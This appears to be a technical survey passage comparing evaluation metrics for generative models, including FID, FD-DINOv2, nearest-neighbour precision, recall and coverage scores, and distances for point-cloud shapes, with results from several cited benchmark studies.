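In this suite, mode collapse means that a generator merges modes, although the term usually means that it leaves them out. The real data come from two Gaussians of equal weight, which move apart until their means differ by 5 in every coordinate. The generated data come from a single Gaussian at the midpoint, which widens as the real ones separate.

To pass Räisä and colleagues' test, a diversity score had to either stay constant or fall, and do the same in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. Staying constant was acceptable because the wide Gaussian still reaches both modes, and falling was acceptable because few generated samples land where the real data are dense. All six diversity scores failed, so the same fault could look harmless or serious depending on the dimension.

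All six fidelity scores correctly fell, but the difference between the real and generated data was easy to detect. At the largest separation, the generated data have a variance of 26 in each coordinate, compared with 7.25 for the real data. If a generator merged the modes without adding so much variance, the error would be harder to detect.

The diversity scores did better when modes were missing altogether. In this check, the real data have ten modes, and the generator loses nine of them, either one at a time or by gradually giving all nine less weight. Coverage and probabilistic recall passed both versions. Recall passed the first but failed the second, probably because a few remaining samples in a mode are enough for the balls around generated samples to cover it, especially since those balls are large where samples are sparse.

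### Are toy tests too simple?

Räisä and colleagues use simple distributions to isolate one fault at a time and to create extreme cases in which the correct value is known. They expect the objection that these distributions are nothing like real data, and reply that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones, where several of the same faults may occur together.

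They answer the objection that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed by saying that every score failed many checks, so every score would still fail some if a few checks were removed. They also agree that an imperfect score can be useful and do not want reviewers to reject new scores for failing a check, but they insist that users know where a score fails.

These results are enough to support the claim that all twelve scores have flaws, but they are less informative about rankings, because each check follows one score as one generator gets worse, while a ranking compares generators with different faults. Some failures also occur only when the data have a geometry that real features may not have, such as 1,000 independent coordinates of equal importance. The suite also leaves out Wasserstein distance, FID, kernel discrepancy and coverage distance.

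### Sample size and dimension

Bischoff and colleagues tested the sliced Wasserstein distance, kernel discrepancy and a classifier test. The classifier test trains a network to tell real items from generated ones and measures its accuracy on unseen items. Nearest-neighbour test accuracy is the same test with a simpler classifier, and in both, 50% accuracy means that the sets look alike.

The first test compared a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with a single Gaussian that had the same mean and covariance. With 50 samples in each set, all three scores failed. The classifier indicated that the distributions were the same. The two distances indicated a difference, but they also did so for two samples from the same mixture. By 1,000 samples, all three gave stable and correct results. The scores needed fewer samples to distinguish a ten-dimensional Gaussian from a copy with one coordinate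 shifted by one standard deviation, because that difference is more pronounced.

Bischoff and colleagues then kept the shift in one coordinate and raised the number of dimensions from 5 to 1,000, with 10,000 samples per set. Only the classifier kept separating the shifted distribution from the true one. The sliced distance averages over random directions, so its true squared value in d dimensions is only 1/d, which is 0.2 for 5 dimensions and 0.001 for 1,000. It did much better when they shifted all the coordinates. Kernel discrepancy also stopped detecting the shift in one coordinate, but this result is less general because they used the same bandwidth (the distance at which the kernel's similarity fades) for every number of dimensions. Users normally adapt the bandwidth to the distances in the data.

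The classifier can be too sensitive to rank generators. Suppose a generator is off by a quarter of a standard deviation in every coordinate. The best possible classifier is right 55% of the time with one coordinate, 89% with 100 and more than 99.99% with 1,000. Small errors in many coordinates can therefore push accuracy so close to 100% that it barely rises for a worse generator. Bischoff and colleagues found this with MNIST images of the handwritten digit 1. They fitted a single Gaussian and a mixture of 20 Gaussians to the images. The mixture's digits looked better, but the classifier told both models' digits from real ones with 100% accuracy.

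A weak classifier has the opposite fault. For one pair of distributions, the best possible accuracy was 65%, but a network with too few samples or too few hidden units got about 50%. Low accuracy counts in a generator's favour, so an evaluator can improve the result by putting less effort into the classifier.

On encoded ImageNet photographs, FID needed more than 2,000 images to clearly separate a diffusion model's output from real images, while the sliced distance and the classifier needed fewer. FID also gave a misleading result on real photographs, with a higher value between two sets of non-dog images than between dogs and non-dogs. If both non-dog sets are random samples from the same collection, their true FID is zero and the measured value is entirely sampling bias, which tends to be larger for more varied images.

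All the scores detected missing classes. Bischoff and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate images from 10 to 1,000 of the ImageNet classes. Its scores matched those of a control set only when it generated images from at least 800 classes. To make the control set, they removed the same number of images at random.

Bischoff and colleagues warned after two scientific applications that different distances can support different conclusions. In one, a classifier could not distinguish a model's decision times from those of real monkeys, but the sliced Wasserstein distance and kernel discrepancy showed a difference. In the other, a classifier easily separated a GAN's chest X-rays from real ones, although the other distances were small. In both applications, every score put the same model first, though the scores differed on how good that model was. Rankings did differ somewhat when the team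 compared nine image generators with ImageNet.

### Particle jets

Physicists test scores in this way because they want generators to replace slow simulations of particle collisions. In *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, Kansal, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for scores that would reveal the faults they expected in simulated jets, the sprays of particles from a collision.

They first filtered the candidates on a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.25, which they distorted in seven ways. The formula for the Fréchet distance shows what that score would give for each distortion with unlimited samples:

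| Distortion | Squared Fréchet distance |
|---|---|
| Shift of one standard deviation | 1.00 |
| Shift of a tenth of a standard deviation | 0.01 |
| Covariance removed | 0.03 |
| Variances and covariance multiplied by 10 | 9.35 |
| Variances and covariance divided by 10 | 0.94 |
| Two different mixtures with the same mean and covariance | 0 for both |

The Fréchet distance therefore ranks both mixtures above a distribution shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, however odd the mixtures' shapes. It also penalises too much spread ten times as heavily as too little spread.

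On simulated jets, however, Kansal and colleagues found that their own version of the Fréchet distance, the Fréchet physics distance, was the most sensitive score for every altered distribution they tried. It uses quantities that physicists already compute for jets, so it does not need an encoder. The result depends on the choice of alterations, because the score cannot detect one that leaves every mean and covariance unchanged. Kansal and colleagues recommend using it with a kernel discrepancy and with Wasserstein distances computed separately for each physical quantity. These one-dimensional distances avoid the bias and slow convergence that they found in the multidimensional Wasserstein distance.

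Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation for removing the bias in FID needed more data here than expected. Kansal and colleagues had to raise the smallest sample size from 5,000 to 20,000 and average 20 measurements at each size to get reliable error bars.

They also tried a classifier test on jets and were surprised to find that it missed a large class of faults typical of learned generators. Bischoff and colleagues had found the classifier the most sensitive score in high dimensions. A classifier test's sensitivity seems to depend on the data and the training, so we can't assume that one study's finding holds for another.

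### Changing the distance or changing the metric

Every test so far has used straight-line distances. Some data lie on curved spaces, such as positions on the Earth or rotations of a molecule, where the evaluator has to choose how to measure distance. On a globe, one can measure along the surface, straight through the interior, or on a flat map centred on a fixed point. In *How Geometry Shapes Generative Model Evaluation on Riemannian Manifolds*, Oberski, Oldenburg and colleagues (2026) computed an entropy-regularised Wasserstein distance and a kernel discrepancy with each of these distances, which gave six scores for the same samples.

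They trained flow-matching generators on three kinds of artificial target: a Gaussian, a ring and a mixture of Gaussians. The spaces had 2 to 512 dimensions and curvatures from strongly negative to strongly positive. For each kind of target, they ranked the results by each score and computed rank correlations, which are 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

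The ranking changed little with the choice of distance but a lot with the choice of metric. The three Wasserstein versions had correlations of 0.77 to 0.91 with one another. With distances along the surface, however, the correlation between Wasserstein distance and kernel discrepancy was −0.07 for the Gaussian, 0.25 for the ring and −0.45 for the mixture. Oberski and colleagues recommend comparing models with at least two types of metric.

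This is weaker evidence about rival generators than it appears. The ranked runs differ in dimension, curvature and random seed, and each has its own target. Both scores change with dimension even when generator quality stays the same, so they can rank the runs differently and still agree on which of two generators trained on the same data is better.

A separate noise test shows one reason the scores differ. Oberski and colleagues added increasing noise to 256 target points and checked whether each score rose with the noise. For Wasserstein distance along the surface, the rank correlation between noise and score was at least 0.99 in every dimension. For kernel discrepancy, it was 0.99 in 2 dimensions, 0.98 in 64, 0.84 in 256 and 0.20 in 512.

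The noise moved each point by about the same total distance, at most about 0.4, whatever the dimension of the space. Typical distances between points grow with the dimension, to nearly 10 for the flat Gaussian in 512 dimensions, and a small move in a random direction hardly changes distances that large. Since the kernel's bandwidth was the median distance, nearly every pair of points had a similarity of about 0.61, with or without noise. Wasserstein distance had an advantage if the reference set contained the same points without noise, because each noisy point could be matched with its original. With independent samples, the noise would have had to be detectable on top of the metric's large sampling bias.

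### Noise and larger sets of photographs

Vashist and colleagues ran controlled tests on real photographs. They propose fidelity distance and coverage distance to replace the scores they criticise, so they had an incentive to choose tests on which these two do well. The results are still useful because the image sets differ in known ways and the tables include other scores.

The noise test compared 5,000 ImageNet photographs with damaged copies, using Inception-v3 features and k = 3. The copies were made by compressing the photographs with a trained network, adding Gaussian noise to the compressed versions and restoring the images. As the noise level rose from 0.10 to 0.225, Precision fell only from 1.00 to 0.96 and Coverage from 1.00 to 0.98, while Recall stayed at 1.00. The damage was visible, but most images remained inside the balls around real photographs. Density was more sensitive,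 falling from 1.13 to 0.93. Fidelity distance rose at every step, from 8.79 to 10.57, as did coverage distance, from 8.74 to 10.30.

This confirms that the two distances respond to damage that has little effect on Precision and Recall. But every damaged image still had its own original in the reference set. In another test by the same researchers, undamaged photographs without a counterpart in the reference set had a fidelity distance of 10.59, even though that set had 10,000 images and a larger set shortens the distance. The most heavily damaged copies therefore scored at least as well as new, clean photographs.

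Vashist and colleagues also compared sets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 real photographs with a fixed set of 10,000, using k = 1. Recall barely changed, at 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50, while coverage distance fell from 10.57 to 9.90 and then 9.56. They regard this fall as a merit because a denser set leaves each reference image closer to some sample. Räisä and colleagues would regard it as a fault, since they require a diversity score to stabilise once the generated set has 1,000 points. All six diversity scores they tested failed this requirement.

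The right view depends on whether the evaluator is judging a set of samples or the generator that produced it. A larger set covers the data better, which matters to someone who will use the set itself. But drawing more samples doesn't improve the generator, so a comparison of generators needs equal sample counts.

### A reversal among real photographs

In the remaining tests, each candidate set had 50,000 real ImageNet photographs, so every image was realistic. Vashist and colleagues changed only which photographs were in the set, by giving 100 of the 1,000 classes a larger share, replacing some images with copies of others, or dropping whole classes. Coverage distance in these tests is the average distance from a reference image to its three nearest candidates, so the values are slightly higher than with one neighbour.

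| Candidate set | FID | Recall | Coverage distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes, equal shares | 0.76 | 0.711 | 10.09 |
| 100 classes hold 50% of the images | 7.72 | 0.712 | 10.26 |
| 100 classes hold 90% of the images | 26.64 | 0.740 | 11.14 |
| 20,000 distinct images, filled up with copies | 1.82 | 0.492 | 10.23 |
| 10,000 distinct images, five copies of each | 3.47 | 0.000 | 10.53 |
| 500 classes | 7.80 | 0.558 | 11.23 |
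| 250 classes | 17.66 | 0.454 | 12.11 |
| 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.362 | 12.99 |

The set that leaves out half the classes scores better on FID (7.80) than the lopsided set, which gives 100 classes 90% of the images (26.64). The lopsided set scores better on coverage distance (11.14 against 11.23) and Recall (0.740 against 0.558). The difference in coverage distance is small, but the ranking also reverses when the lopsided set is compared with the set of only 250 classes. The 250-class set still scores better on FID, while the lopsided set scores much better on both coverage distance and Recall.

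Since all the images are real, poor image quality can't explain the disagreement. The lopsided set still has five or six images of each of the 900 rare classes, and about 450 of each common one. The set with half the classes has 100 images of each class it contains and none of the rest. Correcting the class shares would mean reassigning 80% of the images in the lopsided set and 50% in the other. FID's ranking therefore suits an analyst who needs correct averages, while the coverage distance ranking suits someone who needs at least one example of each type.

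FID and coverage distance put 3 of the table's 28 pairs in opposite orders. Recall orders 10 pairs differently from coverage distance and 13 differently from FID, although Recall and coverage distance are both meant to measure diversity. Recall rises from 0.711 to 0.740 as the 900 classes lose most of their images. This resembles its failure on the fading Gaussian modes, and larger balls around the sparser images could explain both.

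Coverage distance moves in the right direction when the class shares change, but only slightly. When 100 classes grow from 10% to 50% of the set, FID increases tenfold and coverage distance by less than 2%. The scaling rule for nearest-neighbour distances, (Nq)^(−1/d), predicts this weak response. Coverage distance fell from 10.57 to 9.56 when the set became five times as large, which implies an effective dimension d of about 16. If 100 classes hold 90% of the images, each of the other classes has a ninth of its usual number, and distances there grow by 15% (a factor of 9^(1/16)). Distances in the common classes shrink by 13%. Weighting these changes by the equal class shares in the reference set gives a coverage distance of about 11.3, close to the measured 11.14. Vashist and colleagues treat the steady rise as a success, but a user comparing two generators whose proportions are moderately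 wrong may find no useful difference between their scores.

Exact copies make a set look more diverse when the score uses three neighbours. When every image appears five times, the three nearest candidates to a reference image are usually copies of the same photograph. The set with 10,000 distinct images scored 10.53 with copies. Without them, it would score about 11.2, the average distance Vashist and colleagues measured from real photographs to their three nearest neighbours in a set of 10,000 others. Copies would have no effect if the score used one neighbour. Recall errs in the opposite direction. With five copies of every image, each generated ball has a radius of zero, so Recall drops to exactly 0 even though the set still contains 10,000 different photographs from all 1,000 classes.

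## Re-scoring trained image generators

A trained generator usually has several faults at once, such as slight distortions, missing poses and too little variety within a class, and nobody knows in advance how large each one is, whereas a set of altered photographs has one known fault. Scoring the same models with several metrics shows which models change rank. If two of the metrics differ in only one respect, any change in rank between them can be attributed to that difference.

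### One benchmark, three winners

Vashist and colleagues scored 28 released ImageNet generators (counting a model separately for each number of sampling steps) and four more that other researchers had tuned on a metric. They drew 100,000 images from each, using the official weights and default settings, and repeated this three times with new samples. They computed the Fréchet distances against the full training set and the other scores against 100,000 photographs drawn at random from it. FID uses Inception-v3, and all the other scores use the largest DINOv2 encoder.

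The table shows a selection. "Steps" is the number of times the network runs for each image. The nearest-neighbour scores use k = 1 and the same unscaled features as FD-DINOv2. Vashist and colleagues' main table scales every feature vector to length 1, but every reversal described below appears with and without this scaling, except one in Precision that involves BigGAN.

| Generator | Steps | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Recall | Fidelity distance | Coverage distance |
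|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2 + REPA | 250 | 1.03 | 75.6 | 0.41 | 30.65 | 28.84 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 250 | 1.92 | 108.6 | 0.34 | 31.76 | 29.74 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 50 | 3.36 | 168.7 | 0.30 | 33.90 | 30.23 |
| RAR-XL | 256 | 1.19 | 263.4 | 0.24 | 36.62 | 31.30 |
| RandAR-XL | 88 | 1.90 | 243.2 | 0.27 | 34.65 | 31.03 |
| IMM | 8 | 1.69 | 128.8 | 0.43 | 34.79 | 30.29 |
| IMM | 4 | 2.19 | 163.2 | 0.44 | 36.57 | 30.70 |
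| IMM | 1 | 8.11 | 384.4 | 0.37 | 43.40 | 33.06 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1 | 1.48 | 138.7 | 0.32 | 33.72 | 30.04 |
| iMF-M/2 | 1 | 2.09 | 207.6 | 0.23 | 35.81 | 31.22 |
| Drifting-L | 1 | 1.24 | 213.1 | 0.30 | 37.54 | 31.45 |
| Priming-L | 1 | 0.93 | 88.1 | 0.41 | 33.38 | 29.89 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 1 | 2.09 | 318.0 | 0.17 | 41.51 | 34.50 |

Among the 28 untuned entries, Priming-L has the best FID. SiT-XL/2 + REPA, a diffusion-type model trained using another network's features, is best on FD-DINOv2 and both nearest-neighbour distances. IMM has the best Recall with two or four steps.

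Drifting-L beats iMF-XL/2 on FID, 1.24 to 1.48, but does worse on every other score in the table. RAR-XL, which builds an image piece by piece, ranks third of the 28 on FID and 22nd on FD-DINOv2. StyleGAN-XL and iMF-M/2 have the same FID to two decimals but differ widely on every other score. Scores varied across the three runs by much less than these differences, so sampling noise can't explain them.

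Generators also have visible room to improve on the nearest-neighbour distances. With the same encoder, the coverage distance of real photographs fell from 31.29 for 10,000 candidates to 26.80 for 50,000. If that trend continues, 100,000 real photographs would score about 25 on both distances, compared with 30.65 and 28.84 for the best untuned generator.

One-step IMM has higher Recall than 250-step DiT-XL/2, 0.37 to 0.34, although it does much worse on the other scores. Vashist and colleagues treat this as a failure of Recall. One-step IMM's images lie far from real ones, so the balls around them may be large enough to contain many real photographs, as happened with outliers in the tests by Naeem and colleagues. But coverage distance isn't a pure measure of diversity either, because if all of a generator's images are slightly wrong, every photograph is some distance from its nearest sample,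 however varied the images are. One-step IMM could therefore be more varied than DiT-XL/2 and still have a worse coverage distance.

### A new encoder, a new formula, or both

FID and FD-DINOv2 use the same formula with different encoders. The nearest-neighbour distances use the same encoder as FD-DINOv2, but a different formula and a smaller reference set. FID and the nearest-neighbour distances differ in both encoder and formula, so explaining a reversal between their rankings requires comparing each with FD-DINOv2.

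| Pair | Better on FID | Better on FD-DINOv2 | Better on both nearest-neighbour distances | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting-L, iMF-XL/2 | Drifting-L | iMF-XL/2 | iMF-XL/2 | Encoder |
| IMM (8 steps), DiT-XL/2 (250) | IMM | DiT-XL/2 | DiT-XL/2 | Encoder |
| Priming-L, DiT-XL/2 (250) | Priming-L | Priming-L | DiT-XL/2 | Formula |
| IMM (4 steps), DiT-XL/2 (50) | IMM | IMM | DiT-XL/2 | Formula |
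| RandAR-XL, iMF-M/2 | RandAR-XL | iMF-M/2 | RandAR-XL | Two reversals that cancel |

The Fréchet formula also ranks Drifting-L below iMF-XL/2 once the encoder changes, so that result is not evidence against the formula. The comparison between Priming-L and DiT-XL/2 is more informative for choosing a formula. In the last row, FID and the nearest-neighbour distances agree only because changing the formula reverses the effect of changing the encoder on the ranking.

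Priming-L is closer to the real data than DiT-XL/2 on FD-DINOv2 but farther away on both nearest-neighbour distances. This may be because DiT-XL/2 stays near the most typical photographs, which would give it a good fidelity distance, but its narrow spread would raise its Fréchet distance. DiT-XL/2's lower Recall, 0.34 against 0.41 for Priming-L, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Changing only the encoder can move a model from first place to last. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used six encoders to compute the Fréchet distance of 50,000 images from each generator. They divided each distance by that of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, so the photographs score 1. Of 23 untuned entries, a version of Drifting-L that works directly on pixels ranked first with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network like Inception.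 It scored 0.73, which is lower, and therefore better, than the photographs' score. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, it scored 26.49 and ranked last.

Even the name "DINOv2" doesn't fully specify an encoder. pMF-H, a one-step generator, has an FD-DINOv2 of 77 in Yang and colleagues' results and 111 in those of Vashist and colleagues, who used a larger version of the network. Scaling the features also affects the scores. BigGAN's Precision is 0.12 with scaled features and 0.23 without. The unscaled value puts BigGAN ahead of Priming-L, at 0.20, even though BigGAN's FD-DINOv2 of 743 is the worst of all.

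There is less evidence on how changing the formula affects rankings when the Inception features stay the same, because Berthet and colleagues used their sliced distance to rank only checkpoints of a single model.

Some papers change both the encoder and the formula at once. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) compared its sampling method with others on FD-DINOv2 and on a kernel discrepancy computed with CLIP. The new method had the best FD-DINOv2 in all nine settings and the best kernel discrepancy in eight. In the ninth, the unmodified sampler did better on kernel discrepancy, with 0.559 against the new method's 0.602. The model in that setting generates images in a space built on DINOv2 features, so the paper treats the CLIP-based score as the more independent one there. It is reasonable to suspect the encoder, but the comparison can't rule out the formula as the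 cause.

### One network at different guidance strengths

Metrics can also disagree about two settings of the same network. Most diffusion models use guidance, which exaggerates the difference between two predictions of the finished image. If D₁ is the prediction that takes the prompt or class into account and D₀ is the one that ignores it, the guided prediction is

D₀ + w (D₁ − D₀).

At w = 1 there is no exaggeration. Larger values usually give cleaner images with less variety, so adjusting w trades fidelity against diversity without retraining the model.

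Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, searched for the best constant w for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. Four of their results separate the encoder from the formula:

| Best w | Inception-v3 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Precision | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Here the best w depends more on the formula than on the encoder. Replacing the Fréchet distance with Precision raises it by 1.9 with Inception features and by 1.7 with DINOv2 features. Switching from Inception to DINOv2 raises it by only 0.8 with the Fréchet distance and 0.6 with Precision. A higher best w for Precision makes sense because Precision doesn't penalise lost variety. Recall with Inception features was best at w = 1, the lowest value tried, and a score for how well each image matches its caption was best at 11.5.

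FID ranks w = 1.6 above w = 2.4 (13.40 against 15.60), but FD-DINOv2 reverses the order (251.4 against 227.1). Human raters in a small study preferred w = 4.14 to both.

Other papers report similar results. For its SiT-XL baselines, *Sprint* (2025), a paper on more efficient diffusion transformers, used a guidance strength of w = 1.35 for the best FID and 2.0 for the best FD-DINOv2. *Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025) describes a trade-off between the two scores as guidance gets stronger. *DogFit* (2025), which adapts diffusion models to new image collections, found that restricting guidance to the later steps improved FID but had little or no effect on FD-DINOv2 in most collections.

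This complicates the ImageNet table, because each row shows a model at one setting, which developers often choose using a metric. According to Backour and colleagues, the published guidance strengths of EDM2, a family of diffusion models, came from a search for the lowest FID or FD-DINOv2. A model tuned for FID may use weaker guidance than would give its best fidelity distance. A fairer comparison would vary the guidance of every model that allows it and compare the resulting curves.

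### Training on the metric itself

Choosing a setting by FID is a mild form of optimisation. Yang and colleagues went much further and used the Fréchet distance as a training loss. The difficulty is that a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, whereas a training step can handle only about a thousand. They therefore keep running averages of the features' mean μ and second moment M (the average of each feature vector times its transpose):

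μ ← 0.999 μ + 0.001 μ_batch,  M ← 0.999 M + 0.001 M_batch,  Σ = M − μμᵀ.

The loss uses running averages of the feature mean μ and covariance Σ, but its gradient reaches the generator only through the current batch. Training with these averages lowered the FID of pMF-B, a small one-step generator, from 3.31 to 0.81, while training without them raised it to 3.84.

They then tuned copies of pMF-B, each on one of five encoders, and scored every copy with six encoders. Besides those already mentioned, they used MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and SigLIP2, which learns from captions. Again, held-out photographs score 1.

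| Tuned on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

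Each copy ranks first under the encoder it was tuned on. CLIP is the only encoder that none of them trained on, and it ranks the five tuned copies in exactly the opposite order from Inception. The CLIP and Inception columns differ only in the encoder. Training exaggerates the disagreement between encoders because it pushes each copy towards whatever its own encoder detects.

Yang and colleagues propose averaging the six ratios. The average covers more than FID does, but encoders with large ratios dominate it. SigLIP2 and CLIP, the two encoders trained on captions, supply two thirds of the total for the untuned pMF-B, while Inception supplies about 2%. A ranking by this average therefore mostly reflects those two encoders.

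Vashist and colleagues included four larger tuned models in their benchmark, two tuned on Inception alone and two on a combination of SigLIP2, Inception and MAE. None was tuned on DINOv2, so the DINOv2 scores show how the models perform on an encoder they were not optimised for.

| Generator | Steps | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Recall | Fidelity distance | Coverage distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
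| JiT-H, original | 99 | 1.65 | 79.9 | 0.39 | 31.04 | 29.06 |
| JiT-H, Inception | 1 | 0.39 | 124.2 | 0.32 | 33.79 | 30.03 |
| JiT-H, three encoders | 1 | 0.43 | 51.9 | 0.28 | 29.11 | 28.99 |
| pMF-H, original | 1 | 1.97 | 111.2 | 0.35 | 32.87 | 29.69 |
| pMF-H, Inception | 1 | 0.39 | 68.4 | 0.42 | 31.63 | 29.23 |
| pMF-H, three encoders | 1 | 0.43 | 35.9 | 0.38 | 28.72 | 28.63 |

On FID, the Inception-tuned models are about as good as real training photographs and not clearly better. The FID of 0.39 comes from 100,000 generated images, whereas the 0.85 for real training photographs comes from 50,000. The bias of FID is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of images, so 100,000 real photographs should score about 0.4. At 50,000 images, Yang and colleagues measured 0.72 for both tuned models, close to the 0.76 of a real training set with equal class shares.

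There is also a plausible reason why a generator can beat the validation photographs, which have an FID of 1.68. Training photographs score about half that at the same sample size, so the two real sets presumably differ a little, and a generator that imitates the training set should come closer to it than the validation photographs do. *GPIC* (2026), which introduces a large image collection for training and testing generators, reports that several models beat held-out ImageNet photographs on FID but none did on FD-DINOv2.

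The Inception-tuned JiT-H is worse than the original on every DINOv2 measure, including Precision, which fell from 0.28 to 0.22. Part of this decline comes from reducing sampling from 99 steps to one. Without tuning, a single step of JiT-L, which has about half as many parameters, gives an FID of 292, so JiT-H had to learn to produce recognisable images in one step during tuning. pMF-H already worked in one step, and tuning it on Inception improved all its scores. Optimising one metric therefore doesn't always worsen the others, but FID doesn't distinguish these two cases, since both Inception-tuned models score 0.39.

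More aggressive optimisation visibly damages the images. Yang and colleagues deliberately overtrained pMF-B on Inception-based scores, using 100 times the usual learning rate. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and its six-encoder average rose from 13.70 to 50.66. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left the generator unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The pattern was plainly visible but lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also tracked a small JiT model as it trained on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

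Developers can likewise tune models to score well under a better encoder. *GPIC* uses FD-DINOv2 as its main score, strongly discourages training on DINOv2 features or on that distance, and requires developers to disclose any such training.

### Do few-step generators still trail?

Vashist and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that few-step generators still lag behind multi-step ones, and that FID has hidden this. They cite Priming-L, iMF-XL/2 and eight-step IMM, which all score better than 250-step DiT-XL/2 on FID but worse on both nearest-neighbour distances.

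The case that DiT-XL/2 is better than iMF-XL/2 and IMM is fairly strong, since FD-DINOv2 also ranks it ahead of both. Its ranking against Priming-L depends on the formula. Priming-L's fidelity distance is 5% worse than DiT-XL/2's, but its coverage distance is only 0.5% worse. If Priming-L's coverage improves with sample size as that of real photographs does, about 5% more samples would close that gap.

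The two Fréchet distances also deserve weight here because they respond strongly to wrong proportions, which barely affect coverage distance. These generators receive the class as an input, so the evaluator controls the class shares, but a model can still produce too many close-ups or too few unusual poses within a class. Priming-L may match that variation better but produce worse individual images. If so, DiT-XL/2 would suit a user who needs a few convincing pictures, while a user who needs a representative set might prefer Priming-L.

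The number of steps also matters. At 50 steps, DiT-XL/2 does worse than Priming-L and iMF-XL/2 on both nearest-neighbour distances. Among untuned models, the best multi-step generators score better than the one-step generators on FD-DINOv2, fidelity distance and coverage distance. But the best model in the whole benchmark on all three scores is pMF-H tuned on three encoders, which uses one step.

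The three runs per model each draw new images from the same trained network, so they don't capture the variation between networks from separate training runs. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same small diffusion-type model 25 times and drew ten sets of images from each copy. FID averaged 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between copies and 0.14 between sets from the same copy. Tuning the guidance separately for each copy and set halved the relative spread but changed which copies were best, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two orders.

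Dufour and colleagues recommend treating FID gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Drifting-L's FID is 16% lower than iMF-XL/2's, so retraining is unlikely to reverse their order. The 0.5% gap in coverage distance between Priming-L and DiT-XL/2 is harder to judge, because how much FID varies between training runs doesn't show how much coverage distance would vary.

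## Re-scoring generators of 3D shapes, graphs and survey answers

For images, the encoder determines which items count as close. For 3D shapes, graphs and survey answers, researchers often define the distance with a formula instead, and each kind of data has several formulas in common use. Choosing a different formula can change the ranking of generators, just as changing the encoder can.

### Two distances between 3D shapes

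Most of these generators represent a shape as a point cloud, for example 2,048 points on the surface of a chair. Scoring them takes two steps. A base distance measures how far apart two shapes are, and a score then uses that distance to compare the generated set with the reference set. For two clouds X and Y with equally many points, the usual base distances are

Chamfer(X, Y) = Σ_x min_y ‖x − y‖² + Σ_y min_x ‖x − y‖²,

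earth mover's(X, Y) = min over φ of Σ_x ‖x − φ(x)‖,

where φ pairs each point of X with a different point of Y. The first adds up squared nearest-neighbour distances, and the second is the Wasserstein-1 distance times the number of points. So the contrast between nearest-neighbour and Wasserstein distances reappears inside a single shape. Suppose a real chair has half its points on the seat and half on the legs, and a generated chair has the same surfaces but 90% of its points on the seat. Every point still has a close neighbour in the other cloud, so the Chamfer distance stays small. The earth mover's distance is large, because 40% of the points have to travel from the seat to the legs.

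Minimum matching distance is the average distance from each reference shape to its nearest generated shape. It is the same formula as coverage distance, applied to whole shapes. Researchers in this field use it to measure quality, while Vashist and colleagues use the formula on images to measure coverage. Both interpretations are partly right, because the distance increases both when types are missing from the generated samples and when the samples are of poor quality.

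Shape coverage instead matches each generated shape to its nearest reference shape. The score is the share of reference shapes matched at least once. Unlike Coverage with neighbourhood balls, it counts a match no matter how far apart the two shapes are.

### PointFlow's objection

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *PointFlow*, pointed out that shape coverage can be perfect even if the generated shapes are arbitrarily far from the real ones. For example, suppose three reference items are at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and three generated ones are at (1, 1000), (2, 1000) and (3, 1000). Each generated item's nearest reference item is the one directly below it, so every reference item is matched and coverage is 100%, however high the generated items are.

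Minimum matching distance would expose this case, but it can miss a generator that produces mostly junk. Such a generator can still score reasonably well if it also makes one good shape for each mode, because no real shape has the junk as its nearest neighbour. A third score in use at the time pooled the points of all shapes in each set, real and generated, and compared where in space they fell. A generator that produces only the average shape can get a perfect result on this score.

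Shape coverage also has a ceiling. Let v_i be the probability that a generated shape has reference shape i as its nearest. With n reference shapes and n independent samples, the expected coverage is

(1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − v_i)^n],

which is largest when every v_i equals 1/n. The maximum is then 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. Real shapes from the training set scored between 43% and 57% in PointFlow's tests. A generator can beat them by spreading its output more evenly over the reference shapes than real data do.

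Yang, Huang and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour test accuracy instead, for which the best score is 50%. Their main evidence was a sanity check in which they scored training shapes as if a generator had made them. On each of the three older scores, at least one generator beat the training shapes in at least one category. For airplanes, four of the five generators did so on the pooled-points score. The training shapes always ranked first on nearest-neighbour test accuracy.

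The results for cars show how much is at stake. Lower is better in every column except coverage.

| Generator | Matching distance, Chamfer | Matching distance, earth mover's | Shape coverage, Chamfer | Test accuracy, Chamfer | Test accuracy, earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-GAN | 1.27 | 8.74 | 15.1% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
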